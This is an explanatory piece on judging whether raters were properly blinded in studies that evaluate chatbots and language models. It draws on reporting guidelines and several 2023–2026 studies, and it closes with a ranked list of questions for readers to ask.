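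Medical researchers have a more direct standard in CHART, a guideline for reporting studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it from a review of 137 studies, a survey of 531 people and meetings of a 48-member panel (*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, 2025). One of its 39 sub-items requires authors to state whether the raters were "blinded to the identity" of the chatbots.

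Authors can satisfy this item by reporting that the raters were not blinded, so following CHART does not guarantee blinding. The item also covers only the chatbot's identity. In a comparison of chatbots with doctors, raters might not know which chatbot wrote an answer but still know that it came from a chatbot. A completed checklist may not show whether the raters were blinded. In one team's *CHART Checklist*, the entry for this item is only the number of the page where the statement appears, 8.

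*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, published in April 2026, is stricter. It is used to judge the risk of bias in studies that test how well language models answer medical questions. It calls for a description of every measure used to keep raters and researchers from knowing the source of an answer, and for information on "whether the intended blinding was effective". It notes that a model's style can reveal which answer is the AI's, and suggests asking raters whether they could identify it.

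Kahan and colleagues thought the gaps in reporting they found showed that authors often weren't following existing guidelines. The trials they reviewed were written up before the 2010 edition of CONSORT, and reporting may have improved since.

### Comparisons of written answers

Tam and colleagues present a well-known early comparison of a chatbot with doctors as an example of how to report blinding. In that 2023 study, they write, Ayers and colleagues took patients' questions from a Reddit forum and compared ChatGPT's answers with those that physicians had posted there. The raters didn't know the source of any answer or any of the initial results.

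The design supports a conclusion about written replies to strangers' questions, not about medical care in general. Raters could also have recognised some sources, because a doctor's forum post can read differently from a chatbot's answer. In most of the experiments with false labels, people rated a text lower when they believed an AI had written it, so recognising the source would more likely have lowered ChatGPT's scores than raised them.

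*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, published in December 2025, compared five language models by having three blood cancer specialists rate their answers about patients with multiple myeloma. The researchers removed the models' names, metadata and formatting, and put every answer into the same font and layout. They told the raters only that the answers came from different AI systems. This description shows who was blinded, to what and how, and the design is a sound basis for comparing the models' accuracy, which was the main outcome.

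The paper notes that no rater reported recognising a model. This is stronger evidence if the researchers asked than if they waited for raters to mention it. Even if they asked, three raters are too few to show that such specialists rarely recognise a model. If 63% of them could, there would still be a 5% chance that none of three chosen at random could. Any recognition would have favoured the models the specialists already trusted.

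Removing the formatting may have introduced a different bias, because the raters also judged whether each answer was ready for clinical use without editing. A model that had set out drug doses in a clear table would lose that advantage, so the readiness ratings probably understate the performance of the models with the best layouts.

### Comparing blind and open ratings

A study can include both blind and open ratings without measuring the effect of blinding. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, published in March 2026, doctors put their own clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing which system had written each one. The same doctors then rated answers to a different set of questions without knowing where the answers came from. Each of these questions had four answers, three from AI systems and one from a human researcher.

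The difference between the open and blind scores can't be attributed to the label alone, because the questions also changed. In the first stage, the doctors chose the questions, and a doctor who asks about a real patient knows details that affect whether the advice is any good. The new human answers could also have changed how the doctors scored the AI ones.

The order of the stages is also a problem, because the doctors saw all three systems' answers with the names attached before the blind stage and could have learned their styles. If they recognised the systems, their blind scores would be closer to their open ones, and the difference would understate the effect of the names. Using the same questions in both stages and putting the blind stage first would have avoided most of these problems.

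The blind stage alone can still support a comparison of the four sources. The human answers came from researchers trained in reviewing medical literature, who could consult any published evidence but could not use language models. If an AI system scored higher, that would show that doctors preferred its answers to these researchers' answers, not that it gave better advice than an experienced specialist.

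### Audits that don't test the blind

Some evaluations include checks that can be mistaken for tests of blinding. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) reports three blind evaluations comparing new generative models with a base model on 1,885 pairs of outputs. The researchers registered each evaluation before running it, and nobody looked at a result until all the votes were in, so they couldn't stop early because the result looked good. They also registered a rule for excluding ties. The main new model won about 65% of the pairs that weren't ties, or 60.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

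The researchers then ran what they call blinding audits. The rater's choices didn't drift detectably over the session, repeated pairs got the same verdict each time, and the rater showed no detectable preference for the left or right side of the screen.

Checking repeated pairs, left-right balance and drift is a good way to detect fatigue, carelessness and position bias, but a completely unblinded rater could pass all three checks. A rater who recognised the new model's outputs and always voted for them would give identical verdicts on repeated pairs and show no drift. If the sides were random, the votes would also be evenly spread between left and right. To test the blind, the researchers would have to ask the rater to guess which model produced each output.

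### Two blinds for a conversation

When people talk to the system before anyone rates it, a reader needs to check the blinding of both the people who talk to it and the raters. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played patients in mock interviews, and the researchers recruited psychiatrists to rate the transcripts. Before the rating, the researchers removed formatting marks, turn counts and response-length data. To reduce expectation bias, they also excluded raters who had helped develop the system or had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years.

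These precautions protect the scoring of the transcripts but not the interviews themselves, which the actor playing the patient can influence. An actor who knows that the interviewer is an AI, and distrusts it, may give short answers and volunteer little information. A blind rater would then correctly give the interview a low score. An enthusiastic actor could have the opposite effect. Readers should therefore check whether the paper separately states what the actors knew about the interviewer.

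Excluding psychiatrists who have published on AI removes some people with strong views in either direction, but those who remain have expectations too. Asking every rater beforehand how well they expected an AI to do would show whether the panel's expectations leaned one way. The exclusion may also remove the psychiatrists best able to spot an AI's mistakes, because they have studied these systems.

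### Questions to ask, in order

A reader with little time can begin with the questions most likely to change the conclusion:

1. Who gave the scores, and how could they have known which system wrote what?
2. Is the difference between the systems larger than the bias that knowledge could cause?
3. Who chose the prompts and outputs, and did they know which system each output came from?
4. What did the raters read or practise on before they started?
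5. Who decided what to exclude and which result to emphasise, and did they decide before seeing the scores?
6. Did anyone test whether the blind held?

Knowledge of the source comes first because its measured effects are large. In some of the experiments with human and AI writing, showing true labels shifted votes more than hand-picking GPT-2's best poems did. The ranking is rough, and in a particular evaluation the choice of outputs could bias the results more. Testing the blind comes last because few authors report doing it, and a reader can often estimate the possible bias without it.

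*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a good test case for the questions because its procedure looks careful. Participants used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate ten models' answers to 62 questions. The rating spreadsheet concealed the models' names, and the researchers describe the evaluation as blinded.

The main weakness is in the answer to the first question. Before rating anything, each participant had personally sent all 62 questions to all ten models and collected the 620 answers, knowing which model had written each one. Even without remembering individual answers, many would notice that one model often uses tables and another often apologises. They could still use these habits to guess the model after the names were removed. This would probably bias their ratings towards whichever models had impressed them while they were collecting the answers.

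How much this matters depends on the size of the differences between models. Participants scored each answer against a reference answer that experts had validated, which leaves less room for favouritism than asking which answer they liked. A wrong drug dose is wrong whichever model gives it, so favouritism would mostly affect close decisions, such as whether a nearly complete answer deserves a 3 or a 4. In the experiment with labelled health answers, changing the label moved trust by 0.11 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. That experiment measured a different quality and used human and AI labels, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests treating a gap of a tenth of a point between two models as a tie and taking a gap of a full point seriously.

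The answer to the third question is more reassuring. Every participant rated all 620 answers, so nobody could choose only a model's best ones for rating. This assumes that participants sent each question only once. If a participant sent a question again after a disappointing answer, that would have reintroduced the selection problem.

For the fourth, participants practised on five questions with scored example answers. The examples covered the whole scale, which helps participants use it in the same way. They could also bias the ratings if the answers that scored 5 all resembled one model's style, so a reader would want to know who wrote them. The researchers also used a Latin square, which spreads the models and questions evenly over the rating period. This was sensible because each participant spent about 60 hours on the task, and tired participants might otherwise have been harsher on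 whichever models came last.

The fifth question matters less if the authors publish every score, because readers can then redo the analysis with other exclusions. If the authors publish only averages, readers should look for a registered plan and compare it with the results emphasised in the paper.

On the last question, the study had three stages, which were collecting the answers, practising and rating, and participants weren't asked to guess the models in any of them. A few guesses at the end would have been especially informative because these raters had so many chances to learn each model's style. If they had named the right model only about one time in ten, as they would by chance, there would be much less reason to worry about the first stage.

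The researchers could also have avoided the problem by using a script to collect the answers, so that the participants first saw them when they rated them.
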